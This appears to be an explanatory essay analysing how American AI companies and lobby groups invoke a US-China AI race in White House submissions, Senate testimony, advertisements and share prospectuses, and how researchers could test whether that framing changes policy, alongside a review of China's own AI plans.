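# How companies invoke a US-China AI race, and what it does to investment, policy and market concentration

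## What the claim of an AI race with China says, and how its effects can be tested

The US-China AI race is the idea that the United States and China are competing for leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) and that one of them will win. The race frame is the practice of presenting AI development this way. American AI companies, their investors and their lobby groups have appealed to the idea since about 2017, often while asking the government for something, and many politicians of both parties now take it for granted. Critics say the race frame steers public money and light regulation towards a few large firms and pushes everyone to build faster than is safe. Defenders answer that the Chinese government is a capable and hostile competitor, and that losing to it would be worse than hurrying.

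A plain example is the full-page advertisement that the company Scale AI ran in *The Washington Post* on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, telling him that "America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). It directed readers to a letter from Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, on the company's website. Wang wanted the government to outspend China on putting AI to use, and to divide its money as companies do, with about 60% going to computing power ("compute"), 30% to data and 10% to algorithms. He estimated that the government was spending roughly 90% on algorithms. He also asked for an energy plan within 100 days, a review of regulations affecting the AI workforce, and federal agencies that were "fully AI-ready" by 2027. On safety, he wanted rules written sector by sector, and tests for the most advanced models developed by the National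 Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency.

Scale, then worth $14 billion, made its money by using hundreds of thousands of contractors around the world to prepare training data. Moving federal spending from algorithms to data would have enlarged the market for its services. But Wang had warned of Chinese military AI for years, and Albergotti thought it a serious mistake to dismiss such proposals as self-interested hype. Wang's motives, whether sincere or self-interested, don't establish whether his description of China was accurate or whether the advertisement changed anything.

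### Who makes the claim, and what they stand to gain

The companies with the most at stake are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They depend on chip makers, mainly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, and on cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which own data centres and rent out computing power. These roles overlap, since Google trains models, designs chips and runs a cloud, and Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hold stakes across the industry.

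Lobby groups do much of the public arguing about the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes two of them. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, has run television advertisements about the race. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2025, raised over $100 million. The groups are trying to persuade the White House, which can restrict exports, direct federal agencies and issue executive orders on its own authority, and Congress, which would have to pass any broad law on AI.

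People move between these groups. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another Trump appointee, was a managing director at Scale. The Biden administration had similar ties. Tarun Chhabra worked on its chip controls and later spoke for Anthropic before a Senate committee. In that testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in China's ability to catch up. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded two research organisations that shaped Biden's policy. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of the magazine Transformer, according to the magazine's own disclosure.

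Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. One common measure adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Concentration matters here because a few firms both make the race claim and stand to gain from the policies they use it to support. Nvidia gains customers if the US government lets it sell to China, and Anthropic faces weaker competitors if the government blocks those sales. OpenAI would gain from the looser copyright rules it has requested in the name of beating China. Meta benefits from avoiding a break-up, and Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a photographer captured, included the argument that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, argues that describing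 AI as a race turns such companies into strategic national assets, which makes them harder to regulate. Such a firm is a national champion, meaning that a government protects or favours it because it competes with foreign rivals. If the race claim persuades policymakers, it could make large firms larger and give them more money to promote the claim.

### From China's 2017 plan to the talks of 2026

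American alarm about Chinese AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Within a year, Zuckerberg told senators that strict rules on facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes part of the reasoning behind them to a shift in policy circles, from worrying about anyone misusing advanced AI to worrying about China in particular using it.

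Trump kept describing AI as a race with China but changed the policies. In January 2025 he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. That spring, OpenAI and other companies told the government what they wanted in a new federal plan, and in July Trump signed an executive order at a summit called "Winning the AI Race" (Goldman, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*). In December he issued an order that weakened state AI laws. His adviser David Sacks defended it by warning that 1,200 different state laws could lose America the race (quoted in Fortune, 2026). That month Trump also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee, which led critics to accuse him of selling out national security (Babic and Wong, 2026).

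In July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat leading American systems on several tests. Sacks took this as a reason for hands-off regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In September, company leaders and the government reversed their usual roles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

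Two weeks later the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It also adopted Trump's preferred name for all AI, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Researchers normally keep the word for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to the American account, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

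### A race to AGI or a race for market share

People who talk about the race often mean different contests. One is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work. According to Transformer, this version took hold in Washington under Biden because people believed that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first could keep everyone else behind. If all of that is true, a lead of even a few months could be decisive, and it makes sense to deny China chips and build American data centres as fast as possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for a trillion-dollar build-out on these grounds. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

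A country wins the diffusion race if the rest of the world uses its chips, models and standards. Krishnan defined this race most clearly in September 2025, when he said that "the metric is market share", as Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported. He suggested counting the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) that run on each country's technology, though nobody has a good way to count them for Chinese technology. A government that wants to win this race promotes exports. Despite its talk of war, Scale AI has also argued for this, asking Washington to give allies full access to American technology.

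The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about selling American chips to Chinese labs. In the race to AGI, a sale helps a rival train better models. In the diffusion race, it can keep Chinese developers on American hardware and take revenue from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker. Amodei argued that such sales are self-defeating even for a government that wants market share, because the chips can help improve Chinese models. Krishnan, who spoke later the same afternoon, countered that the lost revenue would slow Huawei's technical progress.

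Some positions fall between the two. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) rejects the word "race" because it wrongly suggests a finish line, yet ranks model intelligence above market share and calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months. To secure that lead, Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that any such lead would last. It notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to Chinese labs evading the controls and copying American models. The dispute is therefore over whether the controls fail because labs evade them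 or because denying compute cannot preserve a lead.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Arguments about the claim of a US-China AI race tend not to separate four claims: that a race exists, that companies invoke it, that invoking it changes decisions, and that invoking it speeds up development. Any of the first three can be true while the next is false.

Whether China and the United States are in a race can be tested against their plans, budgets, chip supplies and the conduct of their laboratories, but the answer depends on which race is meant. A Chinese state programme that pooled the country's compute to build AGI would strongly support the claim of a race to AGI. Transformer finds no such pooling, and Chan (2026) told a House committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. But Chan also described a Chinese effort that runs from chips to applications, which fits the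 diffusion race fairly well. There may also be more than one contest. Ferguson (2026) separates a race among a handful of companies from one between two superpowers, and a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the actual race to AGI as mostly between American firms.

The easiest claim to check is that companies invoke the race, because the documents are public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds national security language throughout the leading companies' 2025 submissions to the White House, and *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds industry witnesses appealing to rivalry between countries at the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Counting mentions of China shows how common this language is, but comparing what companies tell different audiences is a better test of whether they use it tactically. If a company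 stresses China to regulators but hardly mentions it to shareholders, whom it can't mislead without legal risk, it is probably tailoring its argument to its audience. If it describes the same danger to both, the evidence for tailoring is much weaker.

It is much harder to establish whether invoking the race changes decisions. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Sacks is well informed, but there are contrary cases. Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding; one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2021, after Facebook executives had warned for several years that breaking up American firms would help Chinese ones, Biden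 issued an order on competition that rejected that reasoning outright.

The standard method for this kind of question is process tracing. A researcher takes one decision, lays out its steps in order, and works out what each explanation predicts at each step. Some predictions must hold for an explanation to be true. For example, if a company's warning about China produced a rule, the warning must have reached officials before they settled on the rule. Failing this test rules the explanation out, but passing it adds only a little support. Other evidence would be surprising unless the explanation were true, such as a clause in the company's own words that is missing from Monday's draft but appears in Wednesday's, after a meeting on Tuesday.

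Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order shows how the minimum requirement works. Trump signed the revocation on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Scale's advertisement ran the next morning, and Sacks later said that R1 proved Trump right. Neither the advertisement nor the reaction to R1 can have caused the revocation, which the Republican platform had promised in July 2024. Earlier talk of a race might have contributed to that promise, but a researcher would have to trace how the platform was written to find out.

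The claim that the race frame speeds up AI development concerns capital spending (what firms spend on lasting assets such as data centres), release dates and the time given to safety testing. A rival explanation is that American labs would have hurried anyway, to beat each other. Observed spending cannot easily separate the two explanations, so researchers also use formal models and laboratory games, where they can vary the talk of a race and hold everything else fixed. Event studies test the narrower question of whether investors react to the claim, by measuring how far a share price moved beyond what the whole market's movement would predict.

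*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of an AI race takes hold. If so, we would expect Chinese officials to cite American statements when they defend faster programmes. Transformer reported a small piece of evidence for this effect. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the American plan's opening line about global dominance made life hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

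### Why timing cannot show cause

Companies speak of China most when a decision is pending. OpenAI wrote its 2025 submission because the White House had asked for comments. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" while legislators were considering the bill. Wang timed his advertisement for a new administration he thought was receptive, telling Albergotti, "They're listening." The pending decision prompted the talk in each case, and Wang's audience was already inclined to agree, so a favourable decision afterwards could mean that the argument persuaded someone, or only that the company timed the argument well.

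The odds that an explanation is true after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. For example, if companies mention China before 90% of the AI decisions that such talk influences and 90% of those it doesn't, the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is one. Learning that a company mentioned China before a particular decision then doesn't change the odds that the talk influenced it.

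Better evidence has to come from cases where the explanations predict different things. One such case is a dispute in which both sides invoke the race. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reports that at one conference in September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz cited the race as a reason to put competition ahead of safety regulation, while the head of an AI governance company cited it as a reason for stronger governance. Amodei and Krishnan drew opposite conclusions from it about chips. A premise that both sides share cannot explain which side wins. In September 2026, Trump answered Amodei by using the race to refuse what the heads of leading labs were publicly asking for, so by then, at least, the argument did not need their backing to carry weight in the White House. Years of company lobbying may have helped persuade the White House, or Trump may have believed the argument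 all along. Only a record of what he and his advisers thought before the lobbying began could show which.

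## What companies say about China in submissions, testimony, advertisements and share prospectuses

The fullest study of how American companies talk about a race with China is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, which the *Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs* has accepted for publication. Liu's article for Transformer draws on the study and traces the race framing in advertisements, white papers, hearings and executives' essays. Over three periods, what companies asked for changed with the government in power, but their claim about China stayed much the same.

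After 2017, internet companies mostly used the claim of a race with China to resist regulation, while defence companies used it to sell their products. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS compared the contest with the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. Scale AI and Palantir, which sells data software to armies and government agencies, pressed for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Transformer puts Palantir's contracts at up to $10 billion. But Defence Secretary Mark Esper had already cited China in 2019 when he urged technology firms to work with the military, so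 it is unclear from the contracts whether the companies persuaded the Pentagon or the Pentagon persuaded them.

Under Biden, the most prominent request was to deny China advanced chips. It came more from Schmidt, research organisations such as RAND, and Anthropic than from companies with something to sell to the Pentagon. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft. Allied democracies would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits for becoming liberal democracies, and confront those that refused with a stronger military.

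After Trump returned to office, companies invoked the race with China mainly to ask for lighter regulation, faster construction and more exports. The head of the American Edge Project, Meta's lobby group, said that a patchwork of state laws would let China pull ahead. The investor Marc Andreessen had gone further in an earlier essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

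*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His conclusion doesn't cover the diffusion race. The AI Now Institute had earlier identified the technology industry and the American defence establishment as the loudest proponents of an AI "arms race".

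The study includes only texts that mention China, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose a company makes 200 public statements in a year, all of them containing requests, and 20 mention China. Someone who read only those 20 might take the mentions of China for a lobbying tactic, without knowing that the other 180 statements made requests too. A hand-picked collection can show that companies made the argument and for what ends, but not how often they made the same request without mentioning China or how much weight they put on the argument.

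Companies' submissions from March 2025 allow a fairer comparison, because they all answered the same White House request. It sought proposals for an AI Action Plan that would make America an "AI powerhouse" and spare companies burdensome requirements. The wording encouraged talk of American dominance, but every company was responding to the same wording, so we can learn something about the companies from how their answers differed.

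### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI's (2025) submission, signed by its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, opens with a sentence from Trump's executive order about American dominance and describes a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the 15-page submission, which connects each of its five groups of proposals to China.

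OpenAI said that DeepSeek's R1 was at best on a par with several American models, and mattered mainly because it showed how close the competition had become. It then listed four strategic advantages that it said China had. Two were the Chinese state's power to marshal resources and its Belt and Road programme of foreign construction, which OpenAI expected China to use to push Chinese AI on poorer countries. The other two were American state laws on AI and copyright rules in democratic countries, both of which OpenAI wanted governments to change or clarify.

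OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year. It argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws burden one side of the race. It proposed that companies that volunteered to work with a federal office receive liability protection, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

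On copyright, OpenAI argued that more data makes better models and that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted works whatever the law says. If American courts decide that such training isn't "fair use", the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, then "the race for AI is effectively over", it wrote. It added that authors would gain little from such a ruling, since Chinese labs would go on using their work.

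OpenAI's argument is weakest where it assumes that losing fair use means losing the data. A company that can't claim fair use can still buy a licence, and Casey Newton, in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if it had to pay. OpenAI could reply that nobody can negotiate with millions of rights holders in time. That is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't depend on China having an AI industry.

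OpenAI warned that if Washington was slow to act, hundreds of billions of dollars in uninvested funds would go to infrastructure projects shaped by the Chinese Communist Party. It supported tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power, and suggested exempting some energy projects from environmental review on national security grounds. In a follow-up that October, OpenAI (2025) again said that America's lead depended on energy, along with chips, data and talent.

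OpenAI tied federal purchasing to China's targets for using AI in its administration and armed forces. It asked for faster security approval of AI tools, a process that took 12 to 18 months at the time. Its suggested criteria included being incorporated in the United States and having a model of the company's own ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI would easily meet the last criterion, but a small firm that builds a good product on another company's model would not.

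OpenAI's export proposal is the only one of the five that is about China. The company wanted to keep Biden's three-tier system for chip exports, with China in the bottom tier, but to move more countries into the top tier and remove the caps on how much computing power those countries could buy. It described the aim in sales terms, comparing the "total addressable market" with the part that American firms could realistically serve.

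OpenAI did not link some of its smaller requests to China, such as asking the government to digitise paper records and to let families spend education savings on training for AI-related trades.

### What the other companies wrote

Google asked for many of the same things but barely mentioned China. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) supports preemption of state laws on frontier models, fair use for training data, faster permits for power lines and simpler federal purchasing. It names China only in a passage on patents, which says that the number of US patents granted to Chinese holders had grown by over 30% in a year. Google used this growth to defend a procedure for challenging patents granted in error. Any large technology company benefits from that procedure. On copyright, Google argued that negotiations with data holders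 are slow and unpredictable, the practical objection to licensing that OpenAI's argument needed.

Google also wrote of a "global AI competition" and said that America's lead was not assured, but its public summary led with AI's value to science. A company can therefore make OpenAI's main requests without talking about China as OpenAI did. This doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere, since two companies can want the same rule for different reasons.

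Anthropic (2025) named China less often than OpenAI did, and mostly in connection with chips. It urged the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and to make high-risk countries sign agreements against smuggling if they wanted data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. It also asked the government to look more closely at a rule that let buyers in many countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Like its competitors, it asked for more electricity (50 gigawatts for AI by 2027) and for much wider use of AI in government.

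Anthropic also used a Chinese model to argue for more oversight. It reported that R1 had no dangerous capabilities of its own but answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was plain. It concluded that the government needed to be able to test both foreign and domestic models quickly. Newton, whose partner works at Anthropic, compared the approach to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter, with national security as the peanut butter and AI risk as the pill. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation and how best*, wrote more generally that the largest companies all had strong views on the plan but wanted different things.

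Microsoft set out its version two months earlier, before Trump took office, in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025). It describes a race to spread AI that the fastest first mover will probably win. As evidence, it cites the history of telecommunications, where Huawei, helped by Chinese subsidies, overtook American and European suppliers in much of the developing world. Countries that had built their networks on Huawei's equipment then found it hard to switch suppliers. Microsoft feared the same would happen with AI, and asked for light regulation and a "pragmatic" export policy. It was spending about $80 billion that financial year on AI data centres, and planned to invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years.

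Outsiders can test Microsoft's analogy, unlike OpenAI's copyright argument. If the analogy holds, countries that adopt a Chinese system early should still be using it years later, even when a better American one is available. If customers can easily switch between AI models, the comparison with telephone networks fails. In early 2026, according to TechRadar's *I do think we always have to think about maybe even worry*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, again compared Chinese AI subsidies with the support that had helped Huawei, though he spoke only of perhaps worrying "a little bit".

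Meta was concerned that Washington might restrict open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global* (2024) predicted that one open standard would emerge worldwide, as it had with Linux and Android, and argued that it should be American. In its March 2025 submission, which Newton obtained, Meta called open models essential to winning the race against China and said that export controls on them would take America out of it. Meta did not mention, Newton pointed out, that researchers had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

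Palantir (2025) described China as the chief challenger but justified most of its requests as ways to cut waste and improve efficiency. It wanted every agency to spend 1% of its budget on AI, to prefer commercial software to custom development, and to complete a flagship AI project within nine months. It mentioned China again near the end of the submission, where it supported strict controls on chips. To enforce them, it recommended software that could trace chips and spot suspicious patterns in global sales, which is similar to what Palantir sells.

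By July 2026, several of these companies were appealing to American leadership without naming China. Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against early restrictions on open models. The French company Mistral was also among the 25 signatories. The signatories conceded that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying. The omission of China may reflect a compromise among the signatories rather than a change of mind.

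| Company and date | How it described the contest | Main requests | How it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 2025 | An "essential race" to spread technology abroad | Light regulation, easier exports to allies, research and training funds | More foreign customers for its cloud |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | America should stay "dominant over China" | Tighter chip controls, federal testing of models, 50 gigawatts of power | Weaker Chinese rivals, more electricity, federal customers |
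| OpenAI, March 2025 | A Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Preemption, fair use, public finance for data centres | Less legal risk, free training data, federal customers |
| Google, March 2025 | A "global AI competition", with China named only over patents | Preemption, fair use, export rules that burden cloud companies less | Less legal risk, more foreign cloud sales |
| Meta, March 2025 | Open models are "essential" to beating China | No export controls on open models, fair use by executive order | Freedom to release Llama worldwide, free training data |
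| Palantir, March 2025 | China as the chief challenger | 1% of agency budgets for AI, commercial software first, strict chip controls | More government contracts, including for tracing chips |
| Nvidia and co-signatories, July 2026 | American leadership, without naming China | No early limits on open models, more computing power for start-ups | More organisations running their own models on Nvidia's chips |

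Each company asked for restrictions mainly on things it didn't sell. Anthropic and Palantir, which don't sell chips, wanted tighter chip controls. Google complained that Biden's last export rule placed a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies, and Nvidia called chip controls "misguided". A company's business therefore predicts the policies it asks for better than its description of China does. This could be because companies choose whichever version of the race suits them or, more charitably, because people notice a policy's drawbacks more readily when those affect their own employer.

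### Hearings and the language of rivalry

Senate hearings are more systematic evidence than a collection of quotations, because the set of hearings is fixed before anyone searches it for mentions of China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines the hearings of 2023 and 2024 using thematic analysis, in which researchers label passages of the transcripts by the idea they express and group the labels into recurring themes. One theme was "AI nationalism", which covers industry witnesses' appeals to national rivalry. The grouping depends on the researchers' judgement, and researchers can't use the method to separate what witnesses wanted to say from what senators wanted to hear, since committees choose both the witnesses and the questions.

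A later hearing shows how much the audience matters. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee took testimony under the title "Winning the AI Race", so neither Altman nor Smith had to introduce the idea of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that the Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, said America had to beat China, and that the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Smith (2025), in *Winning the AI Race*, began his written testimony by calling AI potentially the most useful tool ever invented and saying it would shape how Americans live, work, compete and stay secure.

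Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) uses close reading to connect American talk of an AI arms race to the older racist idea of a "yellow peril" and to the theory of a "clash of civilisations", in which whole cultures are natural enemies. Close reading can find this connection, but it can't establish how common it is or whether a speaker intends it. The 2025 submissions give mixed support. OpenAI and Palantir usually direct their hostility at the Communist Party, which governs China and is a legitimate object of criticism. But OpenAI also blurs the line between the government and everyone who works under it when it treats DeepSeek, a private company, as "state-controlled" and interprets its model's compliance with requests for help with intellectual property theft as a reflection of the party's attitudes.

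### What a company tells its shareholders

A share prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, is written under different rules. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue a company over an important false or misleading statement in its registration documents, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. A company that knowingly gives the government false facts also risks prosecution, but a prosecutor could hardly disprove a forecast that America will lose the race if courts reject fair use.

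A strong Chinese competitor helps a company argue for support in Washington, but it also gives investors a reason to pay less for the company's shares. A company that was merely exaggerating the Chinese threat to win that support would therefore want to play it down before a share sale.

In June 2026, Anthropic asked the government for protection against Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies, which it accused of distilling its models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). Existing export controls didn't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. A careful investor would ask how well Anthropic could defend its lead, which is the question in the article's headline. Six months earlier, Chhabra had told senators that China lagged meaningfully only in computing power, and that its labs used distillation to extract American companies'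 trade secrets and stay close behind.

For shareholders, this means competitors can cheaply reproduce part of an expensive product. Anthropic said so publicly shortly before asking the public for money, which is moderate evidence that it believed the claim. The evidence isn't stronger because securities law would have required Anthropic to disclose such a serious threat anyway, and because any government protection would raise the value of its shares.

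Lawyers fill the risk section of a prospectus with everything that could conceivably go wrong, so a sentence there about Chinese competition proves very little. It is more informative if the company names particular Chinese rivals, says that it has lost customers to them, or ranks them beside its American competitors. Leaving out Chinese competition altogether would be stronger evidence of the company's views, but only about commercial threats. A company can sincerely fear authoritarian AI and not mention it in a prospectus, because a threat to democracy isn't a specific risk to its revenue.

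### Whether executives believe what they say

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage saying that many prominent promoters of the race stand to benefit from it directly, through investments, permissive rules or other influence. That is plainly true of the companies in the table, and it is a reason to be suspicious of their claims. But people who think AI will decide the balance of power are also more likely than others to found AI companies, invest in them and work for them, so their interests would match their beliefs even if those interests had never influenced what they believed. The claim also persuaded people who weren't selling shares. Biden's senior officials told Axios reporters in private briefings that their decisions on AI all came back to China.

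One way to tell whether a company believes its argument or is using it tactically is to check whether it wanted the policy before the stated reason existed. Newton observes that OpenAI and Meta both cited DeepSeek in support of policies they had sought before the company was widely known. DeepSeek can't have been their original reason, though it may have made them more convinced. Meta, at least, had already made the broader argument about Chinese models in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1.

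Companies' conduct also offers evidence of whether they believe their warnings about China. In 2016, two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, Zuckerberg went jogging around Tiananmen Square as part of an effort to win over the Chinese government. He may have changed his mind after his efforts to enter the Chinese market failed, but he gave the warning when he needed an argument against regulation. Meta's release of Llama is harder to judge, because a company that mainly feared Chinese military AI would hesitate to give its models away, but one that feared a world running on Chinese models might release them to prevent that.

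Requests that go against a company's own interests may be better evidence of sincerity, because a cynical company has less reason to make them. If sincere companies make a certain request of this kind half the time and cynical ones a tenth of the time, then seeing the request multiplies the odds of sincerity by five. It is hard to find requests for which the two rates differ that much.

OpenAI made one request that looks costly to the company. It proposed requiring AI companies to give public universities meaningful amounts of computing power. But it justified this by the need for a skilled local workforce, so the request is little evidence of whether OpenAI believed its claims about China. OpenAI also wanted China barred from American AI systems, which would close a very large market to the company, but it already didn't offer its services there.

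Anthropic said that developers, including itself, should have to test their models for national security risks if evidence showed that the risks were critical. It also asked the government to encourage companies to disclose more about testing and security. Google, by contrast, warned against disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets or help adversaries get around a model's protections. Anthropic's request would cost it money and reduce its secrecy. However, it was already testing its models with the American and British governments' AI institutes, so a legal duty would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor starting from nothing. A purely self-interested company in its position might have asked for the same thing, though self-interest makes it harder to explain Anthropic's call in 2026 for the whole industry to slow down.

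Microsoft described Chinese subsidies at length but said that matching them with American public money should not be Washington's main priority. A company that invoked China only to win subsidies would have argued that it should be. Microsoft, however, had more private capital to spend than nearly anyone else and could do without subsidies.

Some critics treat inconsistency as evidence of bad faith. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) calls Anthropic's position incoherent, because an international agreement on AI safety would need the cooperation of the country to which Anthropic wants to deny chips. Chip controls do make such an agreement harder to reach, and Chinese officials might well refuse to negotiate under them. But the United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting the sale of advanced technology to it,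 so somebody could sincerely want both, though achieving both may be hard.

The most serious evidence that companies use claims about China as a tactic is Altman's reported 2017 pitch for government money, in which he claimed that China had an AGI "Manhattan Project". This was a specific factual claim about a secret programme, and the officials he was addressing were unusually well placed to check it. The 2030 target in OpenAI's 2025 submission, by contrast, comes from a plan that China had published, although "overtake us" is sharper than the plan's stated ambition to lead the world.

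The official who concluded that the story was a sales pitch was judging Altman's motive. Even if the story was false, Altman might have heard a rumour and believed it. In that case, we would expect him to have had a source he could describe, to have told colleagues about the programme when there was no money to be gained, and to have dropped or corrected the story when officials found nothing to support it. If it was only a pitch, we would expect him to have mentioned the programme mainly in meetings about funding. OpenAI's internal messages from 2017 and the officials' notes of the meetings could help show which explanation is right.

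## Chinese plans and spending compared with the race claim

In its 2017 plan, the Chinese government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Yaqiu Wang (2026) writes in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the priority has only grown since. A government with that goal is competing with the United States. But a country can want to lead the world in AI without trying to build AGI, so the target alone doesn't support the claim of a race to AGI.

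### AGI in China's national plans

The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is China's most comprehensive national strategy for AI, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ programme of 2015, it promotes the use of a technology across industries, and its most urgent aims are economic growth and relief from China's demographic problems. In the *People's Daily*, the country's top economic planning body compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that no country kept to itself for long.

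The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, mentions AGI. Five-year plans shape budgets and officials' incentives, so a goal in one counts for more than a goal in a speech. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviews all 30 mentions of AI and finds one call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". According to *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, this is the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium reads "exploring" as a hedge. Beijing may doubt that today's methods are the only route to more general AI, or may not want to build a strategy on a disputed concept. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the subject gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

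"AGI" may also be too strong a translation. The Chinese phrase can equally mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of task without necessarily matching people at them. A reader replying to the LessWrong post pointed out that Chinese AI plans had used the phrase since 2017, so its appearance in 2026 looks less like a change in policy.

Some of the planners' other language is more ambitious. Under brain science, they list a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" as something to build, but give no date or budget. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and quantum technology. However, the Plan's passage on self-reliance lists integrated circuits, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing as the examples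 for those measures. AI appears in the next passage, among the frontier technologies. The planners' most urgent language is therefore about things that foreign governments can cut off, including the chips that AI needs.

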